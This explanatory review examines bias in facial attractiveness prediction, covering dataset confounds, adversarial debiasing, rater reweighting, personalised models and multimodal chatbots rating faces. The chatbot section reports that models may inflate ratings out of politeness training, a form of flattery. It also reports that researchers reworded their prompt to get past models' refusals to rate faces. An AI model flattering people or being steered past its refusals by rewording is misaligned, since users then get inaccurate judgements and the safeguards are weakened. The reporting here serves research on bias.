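FairFace was designed to balance race, but it does not hold photographic conditions constant. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They labelled an initial random sample, estimated the ethnic make-up of each country's pictures, and adjusted how many they took from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped drawing on the United States and Europe. Pictures of different groups therefore tend to come from different countries, and may differ in camera, occasion and lighting. They accepted faces as small as 50 by 50 pixels, and a blurred face can lose the skin detail that networks use. Kärkkäinen and Joo say that balancing every combination of attributes is infeasible.

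Even the balance in race is approximate. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training images Hamel and Busch used range from 9,216 Middle Eastern to 16,527 White faces. Differences in age between the groups would distort their average scores, though differences in group size do not. In the German ratings by Ebner and colleagues, middle-aged faces scored lower than young ones by about 11% of the scale. Suppose a model reproduces that drop for everyone over 40, and 35% of one group's pictures show people over 40, compared with 15% of another's. The first group's average would be 0.20 × 0.11 = 0.022 lower, about half the whole spread in the SCUT-FBP5500 network's averages. FairFace includes age labels, so Hamel and Busch could have compared faces of the same age.

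These images also include 12,200 children under 10 (14%), according to AlDahoul and colleagues. The SCUT-FBP5500 volunteers rated nobody under 15, so the network scored these children without having been trained on ratings of anyone their age.

Averaging men and women together can hide large differences too. In *A Facial Attractiveness Account of Gender Asymmetries in Interracial Marriage*, participants rated faces of the opposite sex from 1 to 10. The study's average ratings put the groups in opposite orders for women and men:

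| Group | Women's faces | Men's faces | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 5.51 | 3.78 | 4.65 |
| White | 5.07 | 4.57 | 4.82 |
| Black | 4.72 | 4.99 | 4.86 |

The groups differ by 1.21 points for men's faces and by 0.79 in the opposite direction for women's, so the gap is only 0.21 when the two are combined. Hamel and Busch's tables also combine men and women. A model trained on ratings like these could have a large gap for men and the opposite gap for women, yet appear almost fair overall. The sex of the rater can matter too. In *Let's put a smile on that face*, a study in Europe, both men and women scored European faces above Asian faces only when rating the opposite sex.

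To allow for differences between the pictures, Alvero and colleagues statistically adjusted the scores of their AI-generated faces for apparent age, skin lightness, fullness of the face, blur and 38 other attributes such as hair and makeup. The adjustment left 77% of the score gap between White and Black faces with the SCUT-FBP5500 network and 99% with the MEBeauty network. Age, makeup and picture quality therefore explain little of the gap in these images. The rest could come from the panels' tastes, from face shapes that the 42 attributes do not capture, or from errors in the networks.

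### Do the models amplify the differences?

Hamel and Busch conclude that the models amplify society's beauty biases, and that the bias was "exacerbated" on FairFace. Testing for amplification requires comparing the gap between ethnic groups in a model's scores with the gap in people's ratings of the same faces. FairFace has no attractiveness ratings, so this comparison cannot be made with that dataset alone.

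The comparisons between the two rated datasets can. Here both networks were much less accurate than on their own test faces. The SCUT-FBP5500 network's typical error rose from 0.089 to 0.155 on MEBeauty, and the MEBeauty network's rose from 0.114 to 0.167 on SCUT-FBP5500. Hamel and Busch give each group's average prediction and average error. Subtracting the error from the prediction gives the average rating by people:

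| MEBeauty faces | Average rating by people | Average score from the SCUT-FBP5500 network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| Black | 0.52 | 0.56 | +0.04 |
| Caucasian | 0.62 | 0.65 | +0.03 |
| Hispanic | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Indian | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.59 | 0.66 | +0.07 |

The network rearranged the groups rather than exaggerating their existing order. It did not widen the overall range: the groups' average scores from the network span 0.10, compared with 0.11 for people's average ratings. The gap between Caucasian and Black faces shrank slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. Other gaps grew; for example, Middle Eastern faces were 0.01 above Asian faces in people's ratings and 0.10 above them in the network's scores. Rounding could change any of these figures by about 0.01.

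The network trained on MEBeauty did not amplify the gap in people's ratings when it scored SCUT-FBP5500 faces. People's ratings averaged 0.521 for Asian faces and 0.550 for Caucasian faces, a gap of 0.030. The network's scores averaged 0.593 and 0.588, which nearly closed the gap and put Asian faces slightly ahead. The network still failed both parity tests. Its test statistic for distributional parity corresponds to a face from one group outscoring a face from the other in 52% of random pairs.

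The bias also did not get worse on FairFace. For the SCUT-FBP5500 network's scores on MEBeauty, $H$ was only 229, but with about 2,550 faces this is 9% of the variation in ranks. On FairFace it was 2%, and the spread of the group averages was less than half as wide. Fewer pairs of groups met distributional parity on FairFace (1 of 21, compared with 2 of 15 on MEBeauty), but this is expected with more than thirty times as many photographs.

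Only 3 of the 15 pairs of groups in MEBeauty met error parity, but this result is also ambiguous. The SCUT-FBP5500 network learned to predict the ratings of 60 young volunteers in China, and its errors here were calculated against the ratings of a different panel. If the volunteers would have liked the Middle Eastern faces more than the MEBeauty raters did, a perfect prediction of the volunteers' ratings would count as an error of the kind in the table. The network may also have misjudged faces unlike those it had trained on. Hamel and Busch could have come closer to separating these explanations by reporting the error for each group on the SCUT-FBP5500 test faces, which the volunteers did rate, but they report only the overall error.

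### Changing one feature at a time

Tests on ordinary collections of photographs mix up the bias of an algorithm with the bias of the collection. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) proposes a method that avoids this by generating sets of matched artificial faces that differ in only one attribute, such as skin tone. If the score changes from one face to the next, that attribute caused the change.

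Fernandes, Soares and Arantes (2024), in *Analyzing VGG-19's Bias in Facial Beauty Prediction*, applied the same idea to masculine and feminine features. They fine-tuned VGG-19, a convolutional network, on 6,848 photographs from four collections, 5,500 of them from SCUT-FBP5500. Its predictions for new faces correlated at 0.86 with the ratings, with a root mean square error of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 100 faces from the Face Research Lab London Set and shifted the shape of each towards an average female face and, separately, towards an average male face. They also made symmetrical versions of all of them.

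The network scored feminised versions of both women's and men's faces higher than masculinised versions. The difference was only about 0.01 to 0.02, far below the network's typical error, but it was clear with just 100 faces because the comparison was between versions of the same face. Symmetry raised scores only for women's faces that had already been feminised or masculinised.

The women's unaltered faces also scored about 0.06 higher than the men's. That gap is larger than the effect of feminising a face, but it is harder to interpret because it compares different people, and the women who posed may have been better-looking than the men. Comparisons between ethnic groups in FairFace have the same weakness.

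Fernandes and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups, even though their study has the word "bias" in its title and the London Set includes White, Black and Asian faces. A similar experiment could isolate the effect of one feature on the score by changing only skin tone, or by shifting a face's shape from one group's average towards another's. Fernandes and colleagues did not have people rate their altered faces, so they could not tell whether the network had learned its raters' taste or departed from it. To find this out for ethnicity, researchers would need the people who supplied the training labels to rate the altered faces too.

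## Can a model represent more than one standard of beauty?

Some remedies for models that treat groups of faces differently even out the model's errors between groups, and some even out its scores. A model with equal errors and equal average scores can still predict only one panel's taste. Other remedies change the standard of beauty by changing whose opinions the model predicts.

### Adversarial debiasing

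Boukhari built FairViT-GAN, the hybrid network whose ablation figures match other methods' results, partly to reduce ethnic bias. Its two backbones turn a photograph into one list of features, which goes to two heads. The predictor estimates the panel's mean rating, and the adversary classifies the face as Asian or Caucasian. Training improves each head at its own task, while adjusting the backbones to make the predictor more accurate and the adversary less accurate.

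If $\theta_F$ stands for the backbones' weights, $\mu$ for the step size, $L_{\text{pred}}$ for the predictor's squared error and $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversary's classification loss, each training step changes the weights by

$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{pred}}}{\partial \theta_F} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta_F}\right)$$

The first term is ordinary training. The second has the opposite sign, so it moves the weights in the direction that increases the adversary's loss. A gradient reversal layer between the backbones and the adversary produces this sign change. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. Boukhari set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and reports these results for one test fold:

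| Version | MAE, Asian faces | MAE, Caucasian faces | Gap | Adversary's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 0.222 | 0.257 | 0.035 | 91.5% |
| With adversarial training | 0.211 | 0.217 | 0.006 | 52.1% |

The error gap shrinks by 82.9%. Boukhari also takes the 52.1% accuracy as strong evidence that the features are largely independent of ethnicity, because random guessing between two groups would be 50% accurate.

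But 4,000 of the 5,500 faces are Asian, although Boukhari calls the dataset balanced. A classifier that ignored the photograph and always answered "Asian" would be right about 73% of the time. If the adversary correctly labels a share $a$ of the Asian faces and a share $c$ of the Caucasian ones, its accuracy is

$$0.727a + 0.273c = 0.521$$

Pure guessing, with $a$ and $c$ both at 0.52, satisfies this equation. So does an adversary that recognises 90% of the Caucasian faces and 38% of the Asian ones. It labels too many faces Caucasian, but its two success rates average 64%, well above chance. The 52.1% accuracy therefore can't show that the information is gone. Fifty per cent would be the right baseline if Boukhari had used equal numbers of test faces from each group or averaged the two success rates, but Boukhari reports doing neither.

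It is also unclear which classifier the figure describes, because Boukhari defines it as the adversary's accuracy but then describes it as that of a separately trained classifier. The difference matters because a network can learn to defeat one adversary without removing the information. In an experiment on text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, but a new classifier of the same design reached 56.0% on the same features. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that a simple classifier recovered considerable information after adversarial training, though usually less as the adversary's influence increased.

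The ablation study gives the version without adversarial training an overall MAE of 0.212, which is lower than its MAE for either group, but the group figures imply an overall MAE of about 0.23. The test fold also contains only about 300 Caucasian faces, so chance can change the gap by roughly 0.01. Adversarial training may have narrowed the gap, but one fold is not enough to support a figure as precise as 82.9%.

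Equal MAEs are also a weaker condition than error parity, because the MAE ignores the direction of errors. A model that scored every Asian face 0.2 points too low and every Caucasian face 0.2 points too high would have equal MAEs for the two groups.

Adversarial training of this kind aims at equal score distributions, not equal errors. If the features contained no information about ethnicity, neither could the scores computed from them, and the model would meet distributional parity. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) explains that an adversary given only the prediction pushes towards equal scores, and that it must also be given the true label to push towards equal errors. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) makes the same point about adversaries that are given only the features, as FairViT-GAN's is.

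The two aims conflict here because the SCUT-FBP5500 volunteers rated the Caucasian faces about 0.12 points higher on average than the Asian ones, according to *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*. If adversarial training fully succeeded, the model's average scores for the two groups would be equal, but its average signed errors would differ by about 0.12 points. Boukhari does not report average scores by group, so readers can't tell how far this happened.

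Removing information about ethnicity would normally also reduce accuracy somewhat, because features such as skin tone vary between groups and also affect ratings within each group. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019), adversarial training made a classifier confuse the objects it was meant to distinguish. FairViT-GAN's correlation instead rises from 0.914 to 0.923. That would be surprising, but the 0.914 is one of the figures that match another method's.

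### What equal errors leave in place

Suppose that a model had no errors at all. If $t_P(i)$ is panel $P$'s average opinion of face $i$, the model's score is then $\hat{y}_i = t_P(i)$. It meets error parity for any groups anyone cares to compare, and it is a perfect copy of the panel's taste. Measured against the opinions of another panel, $Q$, its errors are

$$\hat{y}_i - t_Q(i) = t_P(i) - t_Q(i)$$

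which is exactly the disagreement between the two panels. In the five-country study by Voegeli and colleagues, for example, a model with no errors against the Indian ratings would pass any test of equal errors and still score the French women 20 points above the South African women, a gap that is absent from the South African panel's ratings. Boukhari acknowledges that FairViT-GAN predicts one group's average opinion and misses the personal and cultural side of taste.

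Equalising the scores changes more, but it leaves much of the panel's taste in place within each group. The simplest way to do it is to shift each group's scores to a common average. The table shows invented ratings by two panels, the result of levelling the first panel's group averages, and a mixture that gives the second panel one and a half times the weight of the first:

| Face | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 1 after levelling | Weighted mixture |
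|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Asian face | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.16 |
| Second Asian face | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.20 |
| First Caucasian face | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.28 |
| Second Caucasian face | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.08 |

Panel 1 gives the Caucasian faces an average score of 3.6 and the Asian faces 3.0. After levelling, both groups average 3.3. The first Asian face still scores 0.8 points above the second, although panel 2 prefers the second. If panel 1 dislikes a feature that is more common among Asian faces, levelling removes the gap between the group averages, but the scores still penalise Asian faces that look more typical of their group.

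### Reweighting raters and adding synthetic faces

Combining ratings from different groups changes the standard a model learns. Danner and colleagues used ratings from German and Chinese students, and each group favoured faces from its own part of the world. To build AntiDiscriminationNet, they trained networks on both sets of ratings and varied the weight of the Chinese ratings from half to 3.2 times that of the German ones. The gap between the average scores for Asian and European faces was smallest, at about 5%, when the Chinese ratings counted 1.9 times as much as the German ones.

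The ratio has a simple interpretation. Let $G$ be the number of points by which the German raters favour European faces and $K$ the number by which the Chinese raters favour Asian ones. If the Chinese ratings have weight $\omega$ relative to the German ones, the two preferences cancel out when

$$G - \omega K = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \omega = \frac{G}{K}$$

A ratio of 1.9 thus suggests that the German students' preference was nearly twice as strong as the Chinese students'. (In the invented example, preferences of 0.6 and 0.4 give the weight of 1.5.) The weight depends on the strength of the two biases, not on how many people share each taste. It also depends on the photographs. If the European pictures happened to be more flattering, the weighting would cancel that difference too, as though it were prejudice.

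The result is a single new standard, which may match nobody's preferences. In the table, panel 1 clearly prefers the first Asian face and panel 2 clearly prefers the second, but their mixed scores are almost the same. Anyone who sees only the mixed scores would conclude that raters have no preference between the two faces, when they disagree strongly.

In an earlier paper, *Ethically Aligned Deep Learning* (2021), the same research group (Danner, Weber and colleagues) trained one network on Chinese ratings and another on ratings by German students and their relatives. They then trained a third network on features from both, using synthetic "Eurasian" faces that blend Asian and European ones. Its loss was meant to bring the groups' scores together for faces of the same age.

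The AntiDiscriminationNet paper describes a more general version of this loss. This version sorts faces into clusters that share other labels, including age, hair colour and skin complexion, and penalises differences between the ethnic groups' average scores within each cluster. Because every face in a cluster has a similar complexion, the loss does not correct a preference for lighter skin. Danner and colleagues report no separate results for this version.

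Synthetic faces can reduce a model's errors on kinds of faces that are rare in the training data, but the standard of beauty still comes from whoever supplied the ratings, and German students rated the Eurasian faces too.

Both papers report a correlation of 0.960, higher than any of the SCUT-FBP5500 results listed earlier. In *Ethically Aligned Deep Learning*, however, this figure comes from the network trained before the debiasing step, so it does not show how debiasing affects accuracy. The figure may also not be comparable with other results, because the researchers added Chinese ratings of their own and neither paper says whether they kept synthetic images made from test faces out of the training set.

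### One model per group of raters

Danner and colleagues treated their German and Chinese networks as examples of bias to be corrected. Kept apart and labelled with the panel they came from, the two networks would represent two standards. A cheaper design shares one backbone and gives each group of raters its own head:

$$\hat{y}_i^{(g)} = w_g\cdot h_i + b_g$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of features for face $i$, and $w_g$ and $b_g$ are the weights fitted to the ratings of group $g$. The model gives each photograph one score per group, and a large difference between the scores is a sign that the groups disagree about that face. The drawback is that each group needs its own panel of raters.

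How much this helps depends on how far taste differs between the groups. Suppose that two raters from the same group have a correlation of 0.40 and two from different groups 0.30. With large panels, the expected correlations with the ratings of one person are:

| Average used as the prediction | Correlation with one person |
|---|---|
| That person's own group | 0.63 |
| Both groups, weighted equally | 0.59 |
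| The other group | 0.47 |

In this example, people left out of the original panel gain 0.12 when their group joins it, and only another 0.04 when their group gets its own model. A mixed panel would therefore be a reasonable first step for a developer who can't afford several panels.

Testing whether a model can represent several standards of beauty requires different raters as well as different faces. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare their network, *DeepGeoFusion*, with ACBF-Net, which Yan and Ye designed in 2025 to adapt to cultural differences. On SCUT-FBP5500, ACBF-Net reached a correlation of 0.818 and DeepGeoFusion 0.922. But the same 60 volunteers rated every face in that dataset, so adapting to other cultures' tastes could not improve a model's score.

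Critics may object that group models reinforce stereotypes, because they assign people a taste based on their ethnicity, age or sex. Some evidence supports this objection. The experiment by Zhan and colleagues showed that individual taste varies widely within each culture. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, estimated each rater's taste from a sample of ratings and summarised it in four numbers. For the London Set, these numbers explained 71% of the variation in how strongly raters preferred men's faces to women's. But when Higashi used them to guess which of four groups, defined by sex and sexual orientation, a rater belonged to, the guess was right only 33% of the time, against 25% by chance. In two sets of other judgements about faces, the numbers contained hardly any information about the rater's race, sex or age.

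One reply is that a model trained on a single panel of raters is already a group model, even if it isn't labeled as one. Saying that a score predicts the ratings of young volunteers in China doesn't stereotype anyone, but choosing a model for a user because of their ethnicity does.

Researchers can also group raters by their ratings. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (2026) describes a method for images in general that finds people with similar taste and uses their ratings to predict a new user's. *PALATE* (2026) applies a related idea to retouching portraits. Grouping raters this way does not need demographic data, which helps with datasets such as *MEBeauty*, where most raters' details are missing.

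### Personalised prediction

A separate model for each user departs furthest from a single standard. MetaFBP, by Lin and colleagues, separates the taste that users share from each user's own. In the first stage, the researchers train an ordinary network to predict each face's most common rating. They then discard its last layer and freeze the rest to use as a feature extractor for all users.

The second stage trains a new last layer that can adapt to one person. A small extra network, $G$, takes the features $X$ of a face and adjusts the layer's weights $\theta_f$:

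$$\theta_f' = \theta_f + \lambda\,G(X)$$

Here $\lambda$, which Lin and colleagues set to 0.01, is the strength of the adjustment. Training repeatedly simulates the arrival of a new user. Each time, it picks a rater, takes ten steps to fit $G$ to a few of that person's ratings (the support set), and measures the error on other faces the person rated (the query set). It then changes the starting weights so that the same ten steps would have led to a smaller error. This method, called meta-learning, learns starting weights from which the network can adapt quickly.

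In the main experiment, a new user supplies $K$ faces for each of the five possible scores, so $K=1$ means five rated faces. Lin and colleagues trained on 30 of the SCUT-FBP5500 volunteers and tested on 20 others, with different photographs. The correlations with each person's own ratings were:

| Method | 5 rated faces | 25 rated faces | 50 rated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-taste network, adapted to the user | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
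| MAML, a standard meta-learning method | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.786 |
| MetaFBP | 0.807 | 0.806 | 0.813 |

MetaFBP performs best throughout, but Lin and colleagues do not report how well the average-taste network predicted individual ratings before they adapted it to the same few ratings. That baseline matters because fitting a network to five faces can make it worse. Ten times as many ratings improved MetaFBP by only 0.006, which suggests that it was not learning much about individual taste. Its advantage may come mainly from retaining the shared taste while adapting.

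The choice of test faces also makes the correlations higher than they would be in ordinary use. Lin and colleagues drew equal numbers of faces from each of a user's five score levels, so very attractive and very unattractive faces were overrepresented. On a US dataset with faces from all levels of the scale, MetaFBP reached a correlation of 0.511 with five ratings and the adapted average-taste network reached 0.264, but there were only four test users.

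Higashi compared two ways to predict one volunteer's ratings of ordinary faces from SCUT-FBP5500. The average of the other volunteers' ratings had a correlation of 0.777 with that volunteer's ratings, and a personal model based on 500 of the volunteer's own ratings reached 0.778.

DeepGeoFusion, the newest successor to MetaFBP, adapts to a user from ten rated faces. Wang and colleagues first compute the average difference between the user's ratings and the general model's predictions. This average mostly captures how generously the user rates, because disagreements about individual faces can cancel out. In their worked example, differences of −0.2, −0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 average −0.04. Fine-tuning on the ten ratings has to capture how the user's taste differs from the general model's.

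With 50 volunteers for training and ten for testing, DeepGeoFusion's predictions correlated at 0.738 with individual ratings, compared with 0.724 for MetaFBP and 0.701 for an earlier meta-learning method by Lebedeva and colleagues. With 30 training volunteers, the correlations fell to 0.523, 0.502 and 0.485. An ordinary network that correlates at 0.92 with the panel mean should reach about 0.92 × 0.777 = 0.71 for one person without any adaptation. Averaging 30 volunteers instead of 50 would hardly lower that figure, because the mean of 30 is very reliable. The best personalised model therefore seems to gain 0.02 to 0.03 over the unadapted network when trained on 50 volunteers, and all three appear to do much worse than that network when trained on 30.

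### Do users have to supply too much data?

Few people will rate dozens of strangers before using an app, and early methods needed that many. Lebedeva, Guo and Ying (2021), in *Deep facial features for personalized attractiveness prediction*, reached a correlation of 0.54 with 15 rated photographs per person and 0.61 with 35. MetaFBP's five faces sound far more practical, but there must be one for every score. Someone who gives the top score to one face in 50 would have to look at about 50 faces, on average, to find one. (Lin and colleagues met this problem in their own data and duplicated faces when a volunteer had used a score too rarely.)

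Researchers have responded by trying to learn more from each rating. The method that uses ratings from people with similar taste also selects the images that reveal most about a user's preferences. Higashi's model estimates its four numbers from whatever ratings are available. For the London Set, using 20 of a person's ratings raised the correlation with their remaining ratings from 0.590 to 0.622. By the arcsine formula, the model then ranks two random faces as that person would about 71% of the time instead of 70%. The gain was larger for pairs that the average rating could not separate, where accuracy rose from 51% to 57%.

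Modeling individual taste could improve the correlation by much more than the 0.03 demonstrated. With the variances from the Vienna study, a perfect panel mean would correlate with one woman's ratings at $\sqrt{0.50} = 0.71$, and a perfect model of her stable taste would correlate at $\sqrt{0.79} = 0.89$, a difference of 0.18.

More data will not always close the gap, as the 500 ratings from SCUT-FBP5500 show. Seven of those volunteers rated every face twice, and the differences between their individual ratings and those predicted from the averages correlated at only 0.12 between the two occasions. Most of what looks like private taste in a single whole-number rating is therefore chance. The volunteers also agreed with one another more than the London raters did, which leaves less private taste to learn.

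Higashi also tested whether people have opposite preferences or only weigh the same features differently. For faces, different weights were enough to explain the disagreement. Only 1.6% of the London raters, and none of the 60 Chinese volunteers, had preferences that went against the average overall. If this holds generally, a personal model can start from the shared standard and adjust how much each feature counts. It has not been shown to hold between cultures, and Zhan and colleagues found that preferences for skin colour can be opposite in different cultures.

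A personal model is built for the person who rates the faces and does not protect the people in the photographs. If a user consistently gives Black faces low scores, a more accurate model of that user will also give them low scores. The profile of a user's taste is also sensitive. Higashi published the code and overall results but withheld the individual profiles because others could misuse them in hiring or surveillance.

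## Do general-purpose AI models judge faces as people do?

Multimodal language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini can rate the attractiveness of a face in an uploaded photograph, even if nobody has trained them on a panel's ratings. Their ratings are based on what people have written about pictures online and on later training in what kind of answer people like, but nobody has a list of the people whose opinions were used.

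### How captions teach a model about beauty

Companies publish little about how they build these models, but open models give a good idea. CLIP, the network that Li and colleagues used in their beauty model, learned from web images and their accompanying text. It turns a picture into one list of numbers and a caption into another, and training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together. If captions call some kinds of faces "gorgeous" more often than others, the word and those faces end up with similar lists. According to *Don't Judge Before You CLIP* (2025), CLIP predicts human judgements so well probably because people express their feelings in captions.

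Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, measured what 43 CLIP models had learned about faces in this way. They scored each face by

$$s_i = \cos(v_i, t_+) - \cos(v_i, t_-)$$

where $v_i$ is the list for the picture, $t_+$ the list for "a photo of someone who is attractive", and $t_-$ the list for a description of the opposite. A higher cosine means that two lists are more alike. They then compared these scores with people's average ratings of 1,004 artificial faces. The rank correlation for attractiveness averaged 0.28 for models that had learned from 80 million captioned images and 0.50 for those that had learned from about 400 million. With 2.3 billion images it was 0.48, so more data had stopped helping.

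Wolfe and colleagues also found that the more people agreed about an attribute, the better CLIP reproduced their ratings of it. With the largest dataset, the rank correlation was 0.88 for looking happy but only 0.36 for looking trustworthy. This would make sense if training works like averaging, because caption writers' disagreements about a kind of face would mostly cancel out and the model would learn mainly the tastes they share.

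General-purpose models learn the taste shared by people who write captions for pictures posted online. Earlier research summarised in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) found that text and image collections favour youth, whiteness and conventional attractiveness. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label nearly 200 million pictured people in a public collection of web images. How often men and women appeared alongside particular words predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers did not study attractiveness, but their result is direct evidence that such models pick up associations from the captions they are trained on.

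A multimodal language model combines this type of image network with a language model that writes the answer. When someone asks for a rating, the model computes a probability for each possible number and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same face can get different scores. Companies also have people compare answers, then train the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. If people prefer kind answers about faces to accurate ones, this training may raise the scores.

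### Four models and 102 faces

In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Santiago Grandas and colleagues compared GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 with the 2,513 people who had rated the 102 faces of the London Set. The scale ran from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"). All five researchers work for or are paid by Qoves, a company that sells personalised beauty advice, and four of them own shares in it. Qoves could benefit from a finding that general chatbots overrate faces. However, the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and anyone can download the photographs and repeat the test.

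The researchers sent each photograph in a separate request, with no memory of earlier ones, and switched off web search and step-by-step reasoning. Some models refused to rate faces in trial runs, so the researchers added an instruction describing the task as rating images on psychological scales. After that, only Claude refused, in 10 of its 612 requests.

To even out the randomness, the researchers had each model rate the whole set several times and averaged the results. If a single run has reliability $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of runs needed for a reliability of 0.95:

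$$m = \frac{0.95\,(1-r)}{0.05\,r} = \frac{19\,(1-r)}{r}$$

Claude's 0.79 gives 5.05, which rounds up to 6 runs. Grok's answers varied so much that it needed 41.

| Model | Average rating | Reliability of one run | Runs | Rank correlation with human average | Estimate for a single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | 0.79 | 6 | About 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | 0.79 | 6 | About 0.75 | 0.68 |
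| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | 0.70 | 9 | About 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | 0.32 | 41 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

People's ratings averaged 3.02. One person's ratings typically had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the average of everyone else's, so three of the models matched the average ranking more closely than a typical person did. That comparison favours the models, because each person rated every face only once. The last column estimates the correlation for a user who asks only once, by multiplying the reported figure by the square root of the ratio between the two reliabilities. By this estimate, GPT, Claude and Gemini still agree with the average ranking slightly more than a typical person does, while Grok agrees far less.

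The models also predicted individual people's ratings about as well as their match with the average would suggest. A correlation of 0.75 with the average implies a correlation of about 0.75 × 0.59 = 0.44 with one person, and Grandas and colleagues observed 0.43 to 0.46 for the three better models. Two people's ratings correlated at only 0.35, so the models behave like a fairly good average of a panel's ratings. The models' ratings also correlated strongly with one another, at 0.69 to 0.86, so asking a second chatbot is a poor substitute for an independent opinion.

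The photographs and their human ratings have been public since 2017, so the models may have been trained on them. But the models can't simply have repeated the published averages, since their scores were 1.4 to 2.2 points higher. The results apply only to these versions, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may rate faces differently.

### Do the models overrate faces?

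Grandas and colleagues conclude that the models systematically overrate faces, which is true if the aim is to predict people's ratings. But 4 should mean average on this scale, and people rated the typical London face a full point below that, while GPT rated it 0.4 above. American adults were similarly strict in the study by Alvero and colleagues, where real photographs averaged 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 7. Grandas and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the models' ratings reflect a different "average". A sharp studio portrait may look good compared with the blurred and badly lit snapshots on the web.

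They also suggest politeness and safety training as possible causes. No model gave a 1, which fits both ideas, but only Grok gave a 7, so the models seem to avoid both ends of the scale. Language models also don't rate every kind of picture generously. *Comparing ChatGPT and human ratings of affective images* reports that ChatGPT-4 rated emotional images as less positive than people did.

The models' scores have a narrower range partly because they are being compared with individual human ratings rather than average ones. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.57, against 0.66 to 0.87 for the models. Much of the human spread comes from differences in raters' strictness and personal taste, which averaging removes. The stricter measure of agreement between London raters, 0.27, implies that their average ratings of the 102 faces have a standard deviation of only about 1.57 × √0.27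 = 0.82.

AI can also rate faces highly without a chatbot's politeness. Goshtasbi, Hakimi and Wong (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Focus Group Rating of Facial Attractiveness*, tested five face-rating websites on 40 AI-generated pictures of White women. On a scale from 1 to 10, the sites averaged 6.9 and a group of 24 surgery residents averaged 5.0. The sites' scores exceeded the residents' most for faces the residents disliked. The residents' lowest-rated face got 2.3 from them and 5.2 from the sites, while their favourite got 8.3 and 8.0. But three research associates had given the same pictures an average of 6.3 in a preliminary test, so the size of the "overrating" depends heavily on which people the sites are compared with.

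The average score from the five sites correlated at 0.84 with the residents' average, but individual sites ranged from 0.32 to 0.87. The weakest site relied on symmetry and the size and position of facial features. The best used a neural network trained on 100,000 rated photographs. Another site combined CLIP with the SCUT-FBP5500 and Hot-or-Not ratings and reached 0.64.

Kramer (2025), in *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, found weaker agreement for an earlier version of ChatGPT. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, reports that ChatGPT and 63 people rated 40 White faces, and that ChatGPT's ratings correlated at about 0.52 with the human average. When ChatGPT rated the faces again, its two sets of ratings correlated at 0.64. Averaging many runs could therefore have raised its correlation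 with the human average to about 0.52/√0.64 = 0.65. The rest of the difference from the London result may come from the newer models or the more varied London faces.

In another of Kramer's tests, ChatGPT chose between a face that people had rated very high and one they had rated very low. For attractiveness, it nearly always chose the face people preferred, but such extreme pairs are easy. Kramer's test for racial bias was also easy, because it paired the highest-rated faces of one group with the lowest-rated faces of another. ChatGPT picked the higher-rated face in 58 of 60 pairs, which rules out only a bias strong enough to override a very large difference in ratings.

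### The halo effect

People tend to assume that attractive strangers are also clever, honest or kind, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) tested seven open multimodal language models for this effect. They used photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter. Human raters had found 96% of the faces more attractive with the filter, and none less attractive. The models had to choose between two descriptions of each person, such as "confident" and "insecure", in 91 scenarios. The researchers tried every order of the options because order can influence the answer.

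On average, the filter significantly changed the answers in 92.6% of the 33 scenarios that offered a choice between a good and a bad trait, nearly always towards the good one. Over all 91 scenarios, including questions about people's jobs and wealth, the figure was 83.8%. (The abstract by Gulati and colleagues gives 94.8% and 86.2%, which do not match their detailed results.) These percentages count scenarios with a detectable difference and do not measure how large the differences were. The filter may also have affected the answers in ways unrelated to beauty, such as by making the photographs look more professional.

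Kramer found a halo effect in ChatGPT as well. According to Dolan, ChatGPT picked the more attractive of two faces as more intelligent, more sociable or more confident in 92.5% of comparisons. Choosing at random for each trait independently would give $1-(1/2)^3$ = 87.5%, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. The test by Gulati and colleagues is better evidence because it compares two versions of the same person.

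### Why are the gaps between groups smaller?

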